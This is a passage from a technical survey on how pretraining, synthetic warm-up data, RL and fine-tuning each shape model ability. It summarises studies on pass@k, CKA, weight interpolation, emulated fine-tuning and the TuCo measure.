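This sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so m(x) ≥ p(c) P_c(x). A model that has learned m perfectly therefore needs at most −log₂ p(c) more bits to encode the string than a model given the generator that produced it. For a generator with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being drawn, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the string. The guarantee is weak for real text, because a random LSTM that produces anything like Wikipedia must be extremely rare.

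Bloem then trained a pretrained transformer and a randomly initialised one on Wikipedia text, and another such pair on the Linux source code. The pretrained networks reached a similar optimum to the randomly initialised ones, but about a million training sequences sooner. At a higher learning rate, both kinds converged to exactly the same value, though both were sometimes unstable.

That saving excludes the roughly 20 million synthetic sequences used in pretraining. Bloem argues that one pretraining run can serve many tasks. If each task saves a million sequences, it takes about 20 tasks to offset the pretraining, not counting the work of generating the data.

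### A short warm-up before language

More recent work trains models on a small amount of artificial data before ordinary language pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used sequences made by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, with models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Adding 0.1% to 0.3% of such data lowered the final loss. When it replaced some of the usual data, models reached the same loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

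They tested simpler explanations on two-layer networks that learned tasks such as retrieval and addition. Shuffling the symbols within each pretraining sequence kept their frequencies but removed the benefit. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer greatly reduced accuracy, so having weights of a convenient scale wasn't enough. Training a network to have sharper attention, as the pretrained networks did, didn't help either. These controls are good evidence against the simpler explanations in the small networks, but they don't establish why the 1.3-billion-weight model improved.

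Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, warmed up language models on data that simulates a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The model reads a series of additions and removals and has to list what remains. The warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the language pretraining that followed. After fine-tuning, a model with 135 million weights scored up to 3.9 points higher on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, although its language-modelling loss on ordinary text was about the same. It improved on questions where each step depends on the previous one, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts.

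The benefit was also largest when the model trained on the stack data before the language data. Mixing the two worked far less well, and training on the stack data afterwards gave no benefit. This is hard to explain if the stack data simply taught the model a skill it could learn at any time.

Replacing the stack with a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, made the models worse at answering questions than those with no warm-up. The two kinds of data use the same operations and look almost identical, but the queue's contents are easier to work out. A queue always keeps the most recent additions, so the model only has to count the removals and copy the end of the list. With a stack, it has to work out which addition each removal cancelled. The comparison shows that looking similar isn't enough for data to help, but it doesn't separate the effect of the order of removal from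 that of the task's difficulty.

The two studies differ on whether a warm-up lowers the language-modelling loss. Jiang and colleagues found a clear improvement, while Shinnick and colleagues found a similar loss in their 135-million-weight model and a slightly higher one in their 360-million-weight model. The studies used different artificial data. Shinnick and colleagues also used a stronger optimiser and searched for the learning rate that best suited the model without a warm-up. This better-tuned baseline may have left less room for improvement.

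### Choosing the data before reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning often uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes solutions to problems, and training makes those that reach the right answer more likely. A randomly initialised model is useless as a control here, because it writes gibberish and never earns a reward. The pretraining data of most released models is also secret or poorly documented. To find out what each stage adds, researchers have to pretrain their own models on data they choose.

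Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical text and different mixtures of worked problems. The problem sets had recognisable styles, with solutions written as code in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 and in ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with RL on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and tracked which style the models wrote in.

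In nearly every run, RL settled on one style from the pretraining data. A 150-million-weight model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code before the end of its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. The 1-billion-weight model moved towards ordinary language instead, although that was its least common style at the start. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in one mixture, RL settled on that dataset's style and accuracy fell.

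On MATH-500, a harder set of problems not used in RL, the score of a 1-billion-weight model pretrained with TinyGSM alone rose from 4.8% to 9.6% after RL. The score of one pretrained with OpenMathInstruct2 as well rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. The gap between them grew from 28.6 points to 34.0, so the interaction is positive, at 5.4 points, whereas it was negative in the GPT-2 experiments. In relative terms the interaction is negative, because RL doubled the lower score but raised the higher one by less than a third.

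These mixtures differ in more than style. OpenMathInstruct2 adds 14 million problems, a much stronger model wrote its solutions, and some of the problems derive from the training split of the MATH dataset. The 28.6 points can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had tighter control because they generated every problem. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 steps. They then started every RL run from this model and varied the difficulty of the RL problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

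On problems of 2 to 10 steps, RL made the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but it didn't increase the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL increased that share by as much as 42%, provided that the RL problems had 11 to 14 steps, slightly beyond what the model had seen in pretraining.

This appears to conflict with *Echo Chamber*, where RL slightly reduced the share of GSM8K problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, arguing that pretraining had already covered problems like those in GSM8K, so RL could add little beyond making good solutions more frequent. Another result in *Echo Chamber* supports this explanation. On much harder problems from the AIME competition, RL hardly changed first-attempt accuracy but raised the share solved within 64 attempts.

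Neither study can fully separate a new ability from a rare one that RL has made common. If the pretrained model finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 1.3% chance of finding one in 128 attempts, so the problem looks impossible until RL makes correct solutions more common.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept RL the same and changed the pretraining data. The model saw problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-step problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, the model failed to carry the longer reasoning over to it after RL. At 1%, the transfer worked even on 20-step problems. That 1% was about 100 million tokens, so the threshold may not be 1% for a model with far more data.

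They also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that continues ordinary next-token prediction on the 11-to-14-step problems. With what they describe as equal compute, splitting it between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Their formula counts each RL problem as 20,480 tokens of ordinary training. The RL-only run had 100 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which comes to 2.1 billion tokens if the batch size counts problems, or 350 million if it counts attempts. The run with only mid-training used 1 billion, so it is unclear how closely the compute matched.

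## Comparing the finished models

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a 70-billion-weight language model again on different data, and a copy trained from random weights on the fine-tuning data alone would be useless as a chatbot. But researchers can still compare a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from when both sets of weights are public.

Comparing finished networks also helps when retraining takes little compute, because networks with tied scores, like those of He and colleagues' object detectors, can still work differently.

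### Shuffled pictures

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs, clip art, chest x-rays and quick line drawings, using 50,000 training pictures of each kind. They also trained the same network from random weights, and tried two learning rates for both. The lower rate worked better for the pretrained networks, while the higher one generally worked better for those trained from scratch. Pretraining improved the final score and sped up learning on all four datasets. On clip art, it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 74.3%.

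To find out how much of this came from visual features, they cut each picture into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while small ones preserve only fragments of texture. When the blocks are one pixel each, only the picture's colours remain, so there are no edges or wheels left to detect.

As the blocks shrank, both kinds of network became less accurate. On photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's relative advantage also shrank, as expected if it came from visual features. The advantage did not shrink on line drawings, which look least like ImageNet pictures.

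The gain in speed lasted much better. Shuffling hardly slowed the pretrained networks but drastically slowed the scratch networks, even though the pretrained visual features had become useless. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. A convenient weight scale could also explain it, since statistics-only initialisation greatly sped up Raghu and colleagues' ResNet-50. Neyshabur and colleagues didn't include that control. They measured speed by average accuracy on the training pictures, so a network that quickly memorised shuffled pictures would score well.

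The two benefits also came from different stages of pretraining. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from saved copies of the ImageNet network, the gain in speed levelled off at the tenth pass through ImageNet, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving up to the sixtieth. A copy's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would transfer. ImageNet accuracy jumped at passes 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, but copies from just before and just after each jump transferred about equally well.

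### Shared mistakes and similar features

Neyshabur and colleagues next compared pairs of finished networks to see whether they failed on the same pictures. The totals below are sums of their published counts. The x-ray totals cover five yes-or-no diagnoses per picture.

| Pair of networks | Clip art: only one wrong | Clip art: both wrong | X-rays: only one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 1,203 | 3,165 | 13,093 |
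| Two from scratch | 1,631 | 5,359 | 16,207 |
| One of each | 3,461 | 3,263 | 16,750 |

They conclude that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes and scratch networks make different ones. The x-ray counts support this, because the two fine-tuned networks disagreed about a fifth less often than the other pairs. On clip art, however, the two scratch networks shared about 87% of their mistakes and the two fine-tuned ones about 84%. Networks that make more mistakes share more of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it is 0.79 for the fine-tuned pair, 0.77 for the scratch pair and 0.49 for the mixed pair. Pretraining therefore changed which clip art images the network got wrong, but scratch networks were about as consistent with each other as fine-tuned ones.

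To compare features, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one layer of one network, CKA starts with a table K of how similar the layer's outputs are for every pair of pictures. It makes a second table L from the other network, centres both so that their rows and columns average zero, and computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if both networks treat the same pictures as alike and 0 if their tables are unrelated. It doesn't matter which unit in a layer does which job. These are the x-ray results:

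| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and its pretrained original | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning changed the later blocks most, but two separate fine-tuning runs changed them in partly the same way. In every block, the two fine-tuned models were more similar to each other than to the pretrained model.

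The near-zero CKA scores for scratch networks are hard to take at face value. Even random layers tend to give similar outputs for similar pictures. The two clip art scratch networks also had CKA below 0.01 in every block, yet they agreed on most of their mistakes. Raghu and colleagues found much higher similarity between scratch networks in the first layer, though they used CCA and retina pictures. The ranking of the pairs is probably sound, but the exact scores may depend heavily on how the researchers computed them.

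### Walking from one network to the other

The interpolation test checks whether two finished networks lie in the same low-error region. Researchers take the two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and test the networks in between:

w(λ) = (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂, for λ from 0 to 1

At λ = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in the two original networks. The networks are said to share a basin if accuracy stays high all the way from one to the other, and to have a barrier between them if it collapses partway.

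Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some of the averaged networks did slightly better than either original. This held even when one network had trained on line drawings and the other on photographs. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them.

There can be a barrier between two networks even if they have learned the same features. Suppose unit 1 detects stripes and unit 2 detects circles in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. The two networks can give identical answers, but averaging their weights produces two units that detect neither pattern properly. Fine-tuned networks avoid this problem if they keep the arrangement they inherited.

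When Neyshabur and colleagues trained two networks from the same random weights, the barrier between them became only slightly smaller. Something about the pretrained weights, beyond the fact that both runs share them, therefore keeps the finished models close to each other. This is probably because early training from random weights is sensitive to small differences, such as the order of the images, whereas a pretrained network has already learned the main features.

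### Distance from the starting weights

The fine-tuned networks also stayed close together in weight space. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Each fine-tuned clip art network moved about a quarter as far from its starting weights as a network trained from scratch.

Similarity between fine-tuned networks may not mean that they still rely on their pretrained features. The fine-tuned x-ray network moved further from its starting point than the network trained from scratch did (4,984 versus 4,174 on the paper's scale), yet it had much more in common with a second fine-tuned network than scratch networks had with each other.

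A short distance between a network's initial and final weights may only reflect a low learning rate or a short training run. Large networks can also stay close to random initial weights that contain no useful features. Even small weight changes can have large effects. With longer pretraining, for example, the EEG models' weights moved less but their outputs changed more.

A feature may even remain unchanged because the task never uses it. In Kumar and colleagues' two-input example, the weight b₂ contributed nothing to the network's answers on the training examples, but a researcher who judged by distance would call it perfectly preserved.

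Changing the finished network is a better test. Neyshabur and colleagues moved one part of the network at a time back towards its starting weights, added random noise and measured how much performance fell. Later layers were generally more sensitive than earlier ones. They take this as a sign that early layers hold general features that the new task reuses, while later layers specialise. But a layer can also tolerate noise because it contributes little to the network's output, so this evidence is also indirect.

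### Mixing a large model with a small one's fine-tuning

Methods for large language models don't include a network trained from scratch for comparison. They measure what changed after pretraining, so they cover only the pretrained row of the four conditions and can't show what the same architecture would have achieved without pretraining.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, devised a way to vary the scale of each stage separately. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Dividing a fine-tuned model's probability for a token by its base model's shows how much fine-tuning raised or lowered it. Emulated fine-tuning applies that ratio to a base model of another size:

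p(token) = (1/Z) × p_base,N(token) × p_tuned,M(token) / p_base,M(token)

N and M are the two model sizes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With Llama 2, for instance, N can be 70 billion weights for the base model and M can be 7 billion for each model in the pair.

The invented numbers below show how this could work for the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. (He was born in Paris in 1955.)

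| Next word | Large base | Small base | Small fine-tuned | Ratio | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The small fine-tuned model correctly answers the question with a place, but names the wrong city. The large base model ranks the right city above the wrong one, but ranks a year above both. Combining the two models produces the right city.

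Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula with a result about reinforcement learning. If training maximises a reward r minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model, the best possible model has probabilities proportional to p_base × exp(r/β). Any fine-tuned model fits this description if r is defined as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Because this is true of any pair of models by definition, only experiments can show whether a ratio learned at one size will work at another.

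The experiments tested Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and similar subjects. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. Combining a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small fine-tuned model to the large one. The reverse combination, a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning, improved helpfulness more.

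The large base also changed the probabilities of only a few tokens by much. In an answer about the calories in cauliflower, most words had nearly the same probabilities with or without the large base, and the biggest changes were in places such as the calorie figure.

This supports the common view that factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, though less directly than it seems, because "scaling up pretraining" here means switching to a larger network, which mixes the effects of architecture and pretraining. The scores also depend on the judge. Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed on whether an answer contained any factual error in only 61% of 100 cases, when about half the answers had one. Mitchell and colleagues then checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This check covered factual errors, so the evidence on helpfulness is weaker.

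### Splitting each layer's output

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, looked inside the model instead of at its output probabilities. Each transformer layer adds something to a running list of numbers for every token. To split that addition in two, they gave the fine-tuned model's current numbers, x, to the matching layer of the base model:

- pretraining component at layer l: PTCₗ = f_base(xₗ, l)
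- fine-tuning component at layer l: FTCₗ = f_tuned(xₗ, l) − f_base(xₗ, l)

The two add up exactly to what the fine-tuned layer produced. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, sums each component over all the layers for the last token of the prompt and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖ΣFTCₗ‖ / (‖ΣPTCₗ‖ + ‖ΣFTCₗ‖)

Here ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values. TuCo is 0 if fine-tuning changed none of the layers' outputs and approaches 1 if the fine-tuning component is much larger than the pretraining component.

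To check that the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, the researchers multiplied it by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 while the model ran. In Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, a factor of 1.25 raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Choosing the best factor for each subject significantly improved scores on 71% of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, though the average gains were only 1% to 3%.

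TuCo was also higher for chat prompts, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for web text, which resembles pretraining data. For eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89% of the time. For the ninth, a version of Zephyr, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% by chance. TuCo fell on prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

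A TuCo of 0.1 does not mean that fine-tuning supplied a tenth of the answer, because a small change can turn a "yes" into a "no". The pretraining component also depends on the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers. If fine-tuning changed only the first layer, every later layer would receive different inputs and might produce a completely different output, but the formula would still count the later layers' output entirely as pretraining.

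Changes can also cancel out. If fine-tuning adds 3 to a number in one layer and subtracts 3 in another, the sum is zero. This is a problem because Nuti and colleagues wanted TuCo to detect internal changes that don't affect the final output. It sometimes does. As they put more examples of refusals before a harmless question, TuCo rose, while a simpler measure based on the final layer at first fell.

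They also proved that the base and fine-tuned models must end in similar states if the fine-tuning share stays small enough at every depth. The bound on the difference between those states contains the factor (1 + K)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and K limits how much a layer can amplify a change. With K = 1 and 40 layers, that factor is about a trillion, so the theorem gives a reason for using the measure but guarantees little about a real model.

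### New ability or more reliable answers

Reinforcement learning has produced the liveliest dispute about what fine-tuning adds. Researchers test it by letting the base model and the RL-trained model each try a problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has drawn n answers to a problem and c are right, the estimate for that problem is

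pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that has become more reliable should improve at k = 1. If it can also solve new problems, it should keep a lead when k is large.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results over the course of training on 2,000 competition-style problems.

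| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL more than quadrupled first-attempt accuracy on the training problems but slightly reduced the share the model could solve at all. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems within its allowed attempts. An RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved for every number of attempts tested, so this limit doesn't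 apply to all fine-tuning.

They also report that the RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single step that the base model would take once in a million attempts raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

One reply is that the base model's successes after many attempts are lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also right, and by that measure the RL-trained model leads at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for guessing. Of 25 very hard school arithmetic problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, but six problems are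 too few to settle the question for difficult mathematics.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questioned whether the curves really cross. Of nine public RL-trained models, only one showed a statistically supported crossover at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. These tests could easily miss small losses, but the length limits were a problem in themselves. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room in 31% of its answers and its RL-trained version in 12%, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Yang then allowed 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems:

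| RL-trained model | Weights | Change in score, 1 attempt | Change in score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The two smaller models had statistically supported losses, but neither larger model did. A crossover therefore occurs in some models but isn't a general law of RL. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at one attempt comes with a loss at many attempts. If so, AceReason's loss would have to appear somewhere beyond 128 attempts.

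Yang traced the losses to 2% or 3% of the problems, on which the RL-trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Most hard problems became easier for the model. Both effects appear in two AIME problems that the base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Its average first-attempt accuracy on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, but the number it solved at least once fell from two to one.

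The result also depended on the training method. In Yang's own runs from a single base model, all four RL versions fell behind the base at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base throughout.

Other replies concern how long the model trains and what it trains on. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer RL finds strategies the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. This is compatible with ProRL's small loss in the table, because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve slightly more. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the models it tested, more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, later said that its gains had plateaued.

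Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones, based on experiments on transforming strings. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, an experiment with known pretraining data, also suggests this. Combining skills has limits, however. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new strategy.

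When a task combines skills, it is also harder to distinguish a model's ability from its reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 36% of attempts.

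*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) would call this improved efficiency, since it counts an ability as new only if the base model would fail no matter how many attempts it had. But a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly count the ability as new. The RL experiments with controlled pretraining data have the same problem.
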